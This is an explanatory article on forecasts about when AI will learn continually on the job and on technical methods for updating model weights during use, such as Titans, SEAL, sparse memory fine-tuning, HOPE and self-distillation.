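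Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and gives notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never played. He argued that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. The analogy works better for skills that people cannot put into words than for facts such as the start of a financial year.

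Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but Patel did not think it solved his problem. It requires someone to build practice tasks and a way to score them, and nobody had needed to do that for each part of his editors' jobs. A model might one day turn his comments into its own practice tasks, but he thought this sounded very hard.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn at work in a similar way, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably and need many more examples, but Greenblatt saw these as shrinking differences of degree. He also suspected that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already let models handle Patel's podcasting tasks, and that no company had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

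Patel concluded from his experience that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He thought models could do many of the subtasks but could not build up the knowledge of a particular firm that makes somebody useful as an employee. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled completely, because collecting data on each task would be easy enough.

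He then offered two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, an AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. This includes finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices.
- By 2032, an AI can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

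Patel's reasoning for 2032 was fairly loose. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models, which was a reason to choose a late date. But seven years is a long time in AI, and OpenAI had released GPT-1 only about seven years before he made the forecast. He described his probability distributions as extremely wide.

Patel expected AI to become far more valuable once continual learning was solved, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. If one copy spends a year in a law firm and another in a hospital, the developer can combine their experience, so a single model would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a model might quickly become superintelligent, even without further improvements in algorithms. He expected plenty of warning rather than a sudden announcement that the problem was solved, because companies want to release new features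 quickly and customers would see a broken early version first.

Value can jump hugely despite a gradual release only if the early versions are worth little. They might be, because an AI editor that remembers most of Patel's preferences but still needs somebody to check every cut would not replace an editor. But an AI that remembers half of what it learns could also be worth about half as much, in which case there would be no jump.

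### From 2032 to a picture of 2027

By the end of the year, Patel had moved towards expecting gradual gains too. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) compared continual learning with in-context learning, which developers were still improving five years after GPT-3. He predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress. He thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years, until roughly 2030 to 2035, which fits his earlier date of 2032.

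He also no longer expected the first company to dominate the market, because competitors would use the new feature, work out how it was done and copy it. The returns from experience would probably diminish as well. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their clients, but the millionth would be unlikely to see anything important that the others had missed.

In the same essay, Patel made a new argument about timing, based on what AI companies were buying. They were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments where AI learned to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this spending was pointless if AI would soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if it wouldn't.

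Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training pipeline for each small task, such as reading slides prepared the way one particular laboratory prepares them.

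The spending shows that companies did not expect to do without such training immediately, but it is little evidence of what they expected for 2028. Patel accepted that it makes sense to teach every model common tools once, instead of having each copy learn them separately. A company that expects continual learning in two years may also still pay for Excel training that brings in customers next month.

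In June 2026 Patel returned to the subject in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. He answered that a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming task in identical conditions, but cannot send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout without Amazon blocking them. Developers can build imitation websites, but they cannot imitate a court case or an election and run it a thousand times, so a model would have to learn such work from a small amount of real experience.

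Patel also argued that companies were wasting the experience they already had. He estimated that laboratories used 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that almost none of this improved the model. He compared the model to a brilliant graduate student who had never been allowed to take an internship.

He then described what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. A model would work with someone for a week, then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would add what the model had learned to the shared weights. By then, models would improve mainly through use instead of training before release.

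This date, which sounds much earlier than 2032, is for a different achievement, and Patel gave no odds for it. A model could learn something useful from millions of users every week and still understand one podcast's audience much less well than an editor who had worked on the show for six months.

### What other people predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, agreed with most of Patel's June essay. He put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to match the best human programmers around early 2028 and then speed up AI research, so an advance that seemed likely in 2032 could arrive later in 2028. In the scenario, which moves faster, a fictional company trains its best model further every week and then every day, using more and more data from real work. The company starts with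 an improvised method in early 2027 and finds a more elegant one by the middle of the year. Since writing the scenario, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for an explosion in AI capabilities from 2027 to 2028.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Patel's complaint when an interviewer read it to him, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Fortune (2025) dates the interview to 30 July, though Transformer puts the best-known remark in August. Amodei says AI would transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He says ten million Nobel-level biologists who could not read a new textbook would still make many discoveries. He adds that longer context windows would fill many of the gaps, and he mentions ways of updating the weights. He also recalls that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but turned out to need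 only reinforcement learning.

He only then said that there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is not as difficult as it seems. Transformer's quotation leaves out "maybe". He did not describe the evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether he meant an experiment or the general history of the field.

Amodei was more specific when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said there was a "good chance" that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning within a year or two. Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI after each had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, and was at least 95% confident it would happen within ten.

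Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, tried to estimate the size of the missing advance. They used a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that scores a model on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Long-term memory storage, their term for continual learning, was the only ability on which both models scored zero.

Khoja and Hiscott sort AI advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" about the size of the first reasoning models, and changes as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the other gaps but thought continual learning needed a standard breakthrough. Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A model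 with no long-term memory can score at most 90%, so even with full marks everywhere else, it would need more than half the marks for memory to pass 95%. The forecast therefore also implies dates for continual learning. In a later note on their essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these dates.

Ten claims from this period show how differently people expressed their expectations:

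| Date | Who | Claim | Deadline | How testable it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | A company updates its best model's weights daily | Early 2027 | Clear, but outsiders might not know |
| June 2025 | Patel | AI learns "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | 2032, even odds | Fairly clear, though "any" white-collar work is a very high bar |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Patel's standard | End of 2028, even odds | As clear as Patel's |
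| July 2025 | Amodei | "Not as difficult as it seems" | None | Untestable |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | Fixing several faults of AI agents, including this one, takes "about a decade" | About 2035 | Weak, because it gives no separate date for continual learning |
| October 2025 | Khoja and Hiscott | "A standard breakthrough away" | None for the breakthrough; even odds of an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028 | The score is testable, but the size of a breakthrough is a matter of opinion |
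| December 2025 | Patel | Companies release something they call continual learning; the human level comes later | 2026 for the release; about 2030 to 2035 for the human level | The first part is easy to test and easy to satisfy |
| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | It probably "gets solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Clear deadline, but no definition of "satisfying" |
| February 2026 | Amodei | An AI editor matches a human with six months' experience | One to three years, about even odds | Fairly clear, with Patel as the judge |
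| February 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger | Skill files and context solve it well enough | Within the year | Depends on what is "enough" |

Transformer also quotes Karpathy as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. This need not contradict his other remarks. The number of papers remaining can't be converted into a date, since o1 was released long after the papers behind it.

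People also disagreed about whether o1 was the right comparison. The programmer Vitalik Buterin expected somebody to eventually find a "magic trick" that suddenly removed the limitation, as had happened with reasoning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, was less hopeful in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. Reasoning models had come from pushing 10 or 100 times harder on a method that already looked promising. Lambert saw no such method for updating a model's weights as it works, so he considered the necessary breakthrough much less predictable, and if he is right, it could take one year or ten.

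### Whether context, notes and skill files are enough

Lambert did not think this uncertainty mattered much, because he did not think AI needed the breakthrough. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, published in August 2025, he objected to measuring AI against people. He compared AI development to aviation, where engineers had stopped trying to build a bird and were now turning the Wright brothers' machine into a Boeing 737. He argued that language models would never learn continually the way people do, but that systems built around them would certainly learn. Better models with more context would eventually behave in ways users could not distinguish from continual learning, he wrote, without any change to the weights during use.

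Mowshowitz had replied more practically two months earlier in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argued that if a few paragraphs of Patel's writing were enough to make a model useful, Patel could collect good examples and put them in the context window at the start of every session. Patel had also complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undid improvements after summarising a long session. Mowshowitz suggested recording the reason for each improvement in a code comment, as programmers do for each other. He pointed out that companies also invest heavily in training people, who may not repay the cost for years, and that hardly anybody had put comparable effort into teaching an AI one job. He was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates because he expected the abilities sooner.

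In February 2026 Mowshowitz added that a firm that trains its own lessons into a model's weights has to repeat the training for every new release or stay one model behind. The firm can move notes and skill files, which are written instructions the software loads when a task needs them, to the new model the same day.

The policy writer Dean Ball changed his mind that month after using new coding agents. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a complex project, it searched his older projects for similar problems. In one case it found that a data set had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier, and planned for it. Ball thought an engineer learns this kind of thing over weeks on the job, and the model had done it with frozen weights.

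Ball's report is one user's impression, and impressions of coding tools can mislead. In his interview with Amodei, Patel mentioned a study of experienced programmers who felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. But newer models were considerably better, and Amodei said engineers at Anthropic rarely complained about Claude's unfamiliarity with their code. Claude read the code into its context window and learned there what a new employee might take six months to learn.

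Patel answered that programming is a special case because a codebase is already an external memory, recording what earlier programmers did and often why. Most of what a video editor knows about what bores an audience is not written down.

The amount of material also differs between jobs. Suppose an office worker reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day. Over six months, or 125 working days, that comes to 3.75 million tokens, not much more than the largest context windows of early 2026. Patel estimated that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so an editor who watches an hour of footage a day would need about 125 million over the same period.

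Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold a year, which would take them from one million tokens to 125 million in about 17 months. The growth rate depends on the period measured. In the interview, Patel pointed out that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 and had changed much less since. Windows of one or two million tokens in early 2026 were 8 to 16 times as long as those of 2023, an increase that took more than two years. Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem and said that models perform worse on long texts partly because developers train them on shorter ones.

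Memory is a further obstacle. Patel's June 2026 essay uses the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context window. At that rate, the office worker's six months would take up 1.2 terabytes and the video editor's 40 terabytes. Training compressed 15 trillion tokens into the model's 70 billion 16-bit weights, or about 0.075 bits per token. The context window therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights. Newer designs use less memory, but the gap is still too large for a company to keep the experience of millions of users in one context window.

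Patel also argued that compression is good for learning. People remember a few useful lessons from a working day, not a transcript of it, and a few people with nearly perfect recall of tables or nonsense syllables have trouble with abstract ideas. Steven Byrnes raised a more basic objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He argued that a model reading its context can only choose among the kinds of explanation it already has, so a longer context will not help if the right explanation is too far outside that range.

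Patel's side also faces a difficulty, which he described himself. Training the weights takes far more examples than one client can provide. Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests edits to programmers, does learn from use, but it learns only which suggestions people accept, and it does so from more than 400 million requests a day.

The two sides are therefore arguing partly about different jobs. The case for context is strong, and became stronger in early 2026, for work that leaves a full written record, such as programming. It is less clear that notes are enough when the knowledge is unwritten or mostly visual. But Patel did not mention weights in his 2032 bet. If an AI editor with an excellent notes file were as good as a human after six months, and the same were true in other white-collar jobs, the ability would have arrived by his own standard, even though his account of how to get there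 was wrong.

### A survey of nine researchers

A 2026 survey on continual learning was probably too small to give a better date than a list of individual opinions. It was sent to AI safety researchers for a series of articles on the safety of continual learning, and ten people replied. One did not want their answers published. The others included Nikola Jurkovic of METR, Alex Mallen of the research organisation Redwood Research, and several students. Every question was optional, so some had only six or seven answers.

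The survey defined a continual learner as an agent that makes lasting updates during deployment, learns new abilities efficiently from them, and does not catastrophically forget old ones. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that such agents would be widespread within three years, including three who gave less than 30%. However, four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI capable of doing most jobs would be a continual learner.

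The answers to each of the three forecasting questions were spread over 70 percentage points. Some of the disagreement was about what the question covered. One person who gave 40% for widespread use would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security, and another thought the definition was too vague to support a forecast. A third expected to wait 10 to 15 years.

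The writers called the survey fairly low-effort, and it cannot show what researchers in general believe. Even if the seven people had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of researchers with answers below 50% would run from 29% to 96%. The spread of the answers is more informative than their middle because it shows that people who had thought about the subject still disagreed widely.

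### What an uneventful year would prove

If 2026 ends and no AI can learn a job the way a person does, that would be weak evidence for Patel's later date over Kokotajlo's earlier one.

To see why, assume for the moment that each of them believes in a constant hazard rate. If the median is m years away, the chance that the ability arrives within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

Patel's median date, the end of 2032, is 7.5 years after the end of June 2025, and Kokotajlo's, the end of 2028, is 3.5 years after it. If the chance is the same each year, Patel's median implies about 8.8% a year and Kokotajlo's about 18%. The chance by the end of 2026, after 1.5 years, is then 1 − 2^(−1.5/7.5), or about 13%, using Patel's date and 1 − 2^(−1.5/3.5), or about 26%, using Kokotajlo's.

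Both forecasts therefore make failure by the end of 2026 the likely result, with a chance of 87% in one case and 74% in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.17, so a miss favours the later forecast by only 1.17 to 1. Somebody who had considered the two forecasts equally plausible would now give the later one 54%. Further waiting adds evidence slowly:

| Not arrived by the end of | Chance with a 2032 median | Chance with a 2028 median | Odds in favour of 2032 |
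|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 87% | 74% | 1.17 to 1 |
| 2027 | 79% | 61% | 1.30 to 1 |
| 2028 | 72% | 50% | 1.45 to 1 |
| 2032 | 50% | 23% | 2.21 to 1 |

At this rate, the odds would not reach 10 to 1 until 2047. An early success would be more informative. Arrival by the end of 2026 would favour Kokotajlo by about 2 to 1, since 26% is twice 13%.

A confident claim with a short deadline, such as Douglas's about 2026, is much easier to test. If his "probably" means 70%, the chance of a miss is 30%, compared with 91% under a constant rate of 8.8% a year. A miss would then favour the slower forecast by about 3 to 1, provided everybody agreed on what counted as satisfying.

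Neither Patel nor Kokotajlo holds the assumption of a constant rate. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up research, so he should expect the chance of success to be low at first and much higher later. If the chance is 5% a year until the end of 2027 and 43% in 2028, the median is still the end of 2028, but the chance of success by the end of 2026 falls from 26% to about 7%. An uneventful 2026 now favours Kokotajlo very slightly, by 1.06 to 1, because this version of his forecast gives that outcome a higher probability than the constant-rate version of Patel's does.

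Patel expected the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall. Developers had been increasing the computation used to train the best models more than fourfold every year, and he thought that shortages of chips, power and money would end this around 2030. After that, progress would depend mainly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easier ones. If learning on the job follows the same pattern, the chance of achieving it might be 10% a year until the end of 2030 and between 5% and 6% a year afterwards. The median date would still be the end of 2032, but the chance of achieving it by the end of 2026 would be about 15% instead of 13%.

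Watching whether AI is speeding up the relevant research would therefore be more useful than counting years without a breakthrough. In December 2025, Patel doubted that AI could speed up this research decisively. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability, when people had been trying for most of a century. Greenblatt guessed that AI would probably fully automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

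In the February 2026 interview, Amodei estimated that coding models were making work about 15% to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months before. If the chance of a breakthrough rises in proportion to the speed of research, a 20% speedup would raise Patel's 8.8% a year to about 10.5%. Research would have to be a little more than twice as fast to reach the 18% implied by Kokotajlo's date.

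## 2024 to 2026: new methods for putting experience into the weights

In 2025 several research groups already had candidate methods for updating a model's weights as it works, although Nathan Lambert saw none that was promising. The methods differ in which weights they change, when they change them and how they protect old abilities. The published tests all used models far smaller than the best commercial ones.

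### Training on the text in front of the model

The most direct approach is to keep training the model while it is in use. In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights on the input it has just received, before or while it answers. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley tried this with a network that trained on each new photograph by predicting which way up it was, before classifying it. Text is even better suited to this method, because each next token gives the model a prediction to make with a known answer.

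In November 2024 Akyürek and colleagues at MIT applied the idea to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. From a puzzle with three example pairs, their program makes three exercises, each of which shows the model two pairs and has it predict the third. The program makes more exercises by rotating and mirroring the grids, trains a low-rank adapter on all of these, answers the puzzle and discards the adapter. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of ARC's public validation puzzles this way.

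The weights do change here, but only while the model works on one puzzle, so the method does not meet Hou and colleagues' requirement that learning persist. If the same puzzle comes back the next day, the model has to train on it again from the beginning.

A related method uses weights as a substitute for a long context window. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues built a model with 3 billion weights that can look back directly at only 8,000 tokens. It keeps training to predict the text as it reads, so its weights retain some information from earlier pages. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next token as well as a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail, so it might learn how a ledger is organised but lose the amount on one invoice.

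### A memory that changes with every token

Titans, the Google design from the end of 2024, does this compression in a separate small neural network, called the memory (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025). It adds the memory to a model whose attention covers only a short stretch of text. Only the memory's weights change during use.

The memory stores associations. From each token the model computes a key, under which to file something, and a value, which is the content to file. The memory's loss is the squared distance between what it returns for the key and the value it should return:

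ℓ = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

A steep slope means that the token was surprising. The memory then changes in two steps:

Sₜ = ηₜ · Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ · slope of ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) · Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights and S for accumulated surprise. θ sets how much a new surprise counts, and η sets how much earlier surprise carries over, since the words after a surprising one often matter too. α sets how much the memory forgets. During ordinary training, the model learns to set all three for each token.

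Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 4, which stands for April. The loss is (M − 4)² and its slope is −8, so with θ = 0.1 the weight rises to 0.8. If the same pair appears again, with half the earlier surprise carried over and no fading, the weight rises to 1.84. Now suppose α is 1% for every token. After 100 unrelated tokens, 37% of the stored value is left, and after 1,000, almost none is. The model can keep a fact for longer by using a smaller α, but this leaves less room in the memory for new facts.

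Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights, the largest on 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, two versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a similar transformer. The difference was much bigger on long texts. In one test, a model had to find a single item in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. The best version of Titans succeeded 95.2% of the time, while an earlier model based on test-time training scored zero. When the researchers removed the memory's ability to forget, accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

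These tests measure how well a model handles one long text, not whether it gains lasting abilities. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, came closer to testing that. Google had released no code, so they built a lightweight version of Titans from its description. Adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. But when they froze the main network and let only the memory learn from news articles, 50 passes through the text changed the scores by no more than the fourth decimal place. They suspected that the frozen network kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The result suggests that adding a memory to a frozen model may not be enough for lasting learning, but it does not refute Google's result, because the rebuilt model filled in missing words instead of continuing a text.

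### Models that write their own study material

SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in June 2025, has a language model write out the consequences of new information and train on them. An accountant who learns that a firm's financial year begins in April immediately sees that the first quarter ends in June and that a January invoice belongs to the fourth quarter. A model that trains on only that sentence may learn little more than its wording.

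The model also learns which kinds of notes work. It reads a passage and drafts several sets of notes. For each set, the program uses a low-rank adapter to train a separate copy of the model on the notes, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it. Drafts that improve the answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The program then trains the original model to write more like the successful drafts, and repeats the process.

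The main test used a model with 7 billion weights and paragraphs from Wikipedia. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for the same set-up. Before training, the model answered 31.9% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this to only 33.4%, while SEAL raised it to 46.7%. When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL still reached 43.2%, compared with 32.0% for training on the passages alone. A model can therefore learn far more from the same text by rewriting it first, which helps when a single customer provides few corrections.

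SEAL does little to protect what the model already knows. When Zweiger and colleagues gave it passages one after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones. SEAL is also slow, because every draft requires a small training run of 30 to 45 seconds. At 40 seconds each, 1,000 drafts take about 11 hours. Someone also has to supply the questions used to distinguish good notes from bad ones, and an accountant correcting the model is unlikely to want to write questions for every correction.

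Cartridges, a Stanford method from the same month, also trains on text that the model writes, but it doesn't change the model's weights. A model stores lists of numbers for the tokens it reads. A cartridge is a much shorter set of these lists, whose values are learned in training. The model first writes many imaginary conversations about a document. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model answers with it as it would with the whole document in its context window.

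In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, cartridges matched the performance of the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. A model with the design of Llama 3 8B needs about 13 gigabytes to hold a 100,000-token manual in its context window. At that ratio, a cartridge would need about 340 megabytes. Cartridges are most useful for a document that many people consult, since the training happens only once. Because the model's weights stay frozen, a cartridge cannot damage the model's other abilities when it is not loaded. But each cartridge stores a particular text, so a firm that changes its manual every day would have to keep retraining the cartridge.

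### Changing 500 slots out of a million

In October 2025 Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley proposed changing only the few weights needed to store a new fact. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, requires a model in which a memory layer with about a million slots replaces one of the usual layers. For each token, the model picks a few dozen relevant slots and combines their contents.

The difficulty is to find slots that matter for the new fact and for little else. The researchers borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

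score of slot i = share of the new text's reads that go to slot i × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. Suppose N is 1,000. One slot receives 5% of the reads for the sentence about April, but 999 of the reference batches also use it, perhaps because it helps with grammar. Its score is 0.05 × log(1001/1000), or about 0.00005. Another slot receives 2% of the reads, but nine reference batches use it, so its score is 0.02 × log(1001/10), or about 0.09. Training changes the second slot but not the first.

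Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 new facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then measured how much its score fell on a separate set of general questions. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with a low-rank adapter. It fell by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which changed only the 500 highest-scoring memory slots at each training step, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

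This is a large improvement, and the update needs no old data except counts of how often ordinary text uses each slot. But the idea is close to French's networks of the early 1990s, which forgot less and also generalised less well. A slot that holds one firm's financial year is unlikely to make a model better at accounting, so the method may suit facts better than skills. A test with 1,000 facts is also too small to show what happens when the model runs out of spare slots.

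### Layers that learn at different speeds

In November 2025, the Google group behind Titans presented a more ambitious design in *Nested Learning* (2025), which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run inside one another at different speeds. In a standard transformer, attention adapts at every token but keeps nothing once the text is gone, while the weights never change after training. HOPE, the model built on this idea, adds speeds between these two extremes.

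It does this with a chain of layers. Each layer has its own chunk length. It holds its weights fixed through a chunk, adds up the slopes of the loss for the tokens it reads, and changes once at the end:

new weights = old weights − sum over the chunk of (step size × slope of the loss)

If three layers have chunks of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, the first updates ten times while the model reads 10,000 tokens, the second twice and the third once. A passing remark affects mainly the fast layer. Information that recurs is more likely to reach the slow layers, which also hold the oldest knowledge. The full version of HOPE also replaces attention with a memory like that of Titans, except that this memory learns how to produce its own keys, values and step sizes as the model reads.

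According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, the largest HOPE model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and learned from 100 billion tokens. The researchers also converted an existing 8-billion-weight Llama model. They kept its ordinary attention, replaced its fixed layers with ones that update at different speeds, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens.

The most informative experiment used two languages the model had not seen in training: Manchu, and Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia. The model read material on one language and then the other, and had to translate both into English. With in-context learning alone, its performance fell almost to its level before reading anything. Versions of HOPE with more speeds retained more of what they had learned, and the one with three nearly matched its scores from learning each language separately.

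Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the data and decide when each part of the model should update. In his view, a system that learned like a person would gather its own data from new experience, work out what problem it was facing, and learn the answer without overwriting old memories. He also warned that a model with several learning systems would be hard to control, because nobody would know which one had caused a mistake.

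"A little bit" understates the translation result, where the model kept nearly everything. But Liu's broader point holds, because the experiment used two tidy sets of language material, one after the other, and nobody tested whether HOPE could learn a new skill from messy work. When an investor asked the lead author, Ali Behrouz, how far the results went towards continual learning, he replied that they might be enough, "but I doubt that".

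HOPE would also be awkward to offer as a service. A Titans model changes only its small memory, but almost all of HOPE's weights can change in a session. Each customer would therefore need something close to a full copy of the model.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The methods described so far protect old abilities by limiting which weights can change. Another approach limits how much the model's behaviour changes. The evidence for it came from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025), which found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates answers written by someone else.

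To explain the difference, they measured how much the model's answers to the new task had shifted. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_old(y) · log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. The sum runs over all possible answers, and the researchers averaged it over many requests. The average is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and grows large when the new model almost never gives answers that the old one often gave.

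Suppose the accountant's assistant can produce three kinds of quarterly summary. It often starts the year in January, which is wrong. Sometimes it gets the months right and sets out the table in its usual way. Occasionally it gets them right and uses a layout that a human expert prefers. Two kinds of training both raise its success rate from 40% to 90%:

| Summary | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating the expert |
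|---|---|---|---|
| Right months, usual layout | 30% | 67.5% | 1% |
| Right months, expert's layout | 10% | 22.5% | 89% |
| Wrong months | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Divergence from the old model | 0 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

Reinforcement learning rewards both kinds of correct answer. The model produces the first kind three times as often as the second, so it is also trained on the first kind three times as often, and the ratio in this example stays the same. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the expert's answers, no matter how much they differ from its own. The change of layout doesn't raise the success rate, but it accounts for the whole difference between 0.75 and 1.88. Learning the new layout also changes weights that other tasks use.

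Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a small image network, where they could calculate the ideal training answers. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers as close as possible to the network's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from staying close to the old behaviour, which reinforcement learning does because it trains on the model's own attempts. Penalising wrong answers made little difference. In the small network, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, much more than in the language models.

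Later results fit this picture. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on written solutions from four areas of competition mathematics, one area after another. Its score on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell from 63.0% to 7.6%, and its average score on the four areas it had practised also fell. When the same model instead learned three tasks for AI agents, such as shopping on a simulated website, by reinforcement learning, its score on the school problems stayed at 63.0%. The tasks were different, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. When Liu and colleagues attached to each competition problem a general procedure that the model already knew, training on written solutions lowered the school score only to 39.2%.

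A model that trains on its own attempts cannot practise behaviour it never tries. If the assistant always starts the year in January, it is never rewarded for starting in April. The accountant's correction contains the missing information, but ordinary reinforcement learning can use it only as a low score.

### Learning from oneself with a note

On-policy self-distillation makes use of the correction by having the same model play two parts. The teacher has the correction in its context and the student does not. The student writes an answer, and the training program compares the two at each token:

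loss at one token = Σ p_student(v) · log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and after enough adjustments the student answers as if it had the note.

Suppose the student is about to name the first month of the year. It gives January a probability of 90% and April 10%, while the teacher, which has the correction in its context, gives January 5% and April 95%. The loss at that token is 2.38. A few words later, both give the word "total" nearly the same probability, so the loss is close to zero. Training therefore pushes the student to change the month but not the sums. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, lowers the probability of every token in a wrong summary, and some common kinds cannot learn from a single draft, whereas self-distillation can.

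The student stays close to its old behaviour because it trains on text it wrote itself, and because its teacher is the same model given a note with a little extra information, so their predictions mostly match. In January 2026 Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues published *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, in which the note is a worked example of the task. A single model trained this way learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, but lost them under supervised fine-tuning. On science questions, the method did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, about 4 points better with 7 billion and about 7 points better with 14 billion. Small models make poor teachers because they are worse at using a note. If the trend continues, the method could work considerably better in larger commercial models, though three model sizes are limited evidence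 for that.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tried it on a model that was in use at the time. Their system sits behind an ordinary chat interface. It saves each conversation in a replay buffer, trains a low-rank adapter on a second chip, and loads the new adapter while the model goes on answering. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it out of them, and the attacker kept adapting. There were 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the model went through them in order:

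| Method | Success on groups not yet met | Loss on earlier groups, in points | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Best ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The first column of results is the most informative, because the final score includes scenarios that the model had trained on. Improving from about 27% to 61% on unseen scenarios after so little experience is impressive. The replay buffer mattered a great deal. Reusing each conversation for up to 25 updates helped ordinary reinforcement learning, but 50 updates made its training unstable, whereas self-distillation still worked with 50. Putting examples in the context window did not help this model, but a larger model might have used them better, so the comparison with in-context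 learning is not conclusive. Fallah and colleagues also had software that could check whether a response broke the rules, and an accountant has no such software for most of the job.

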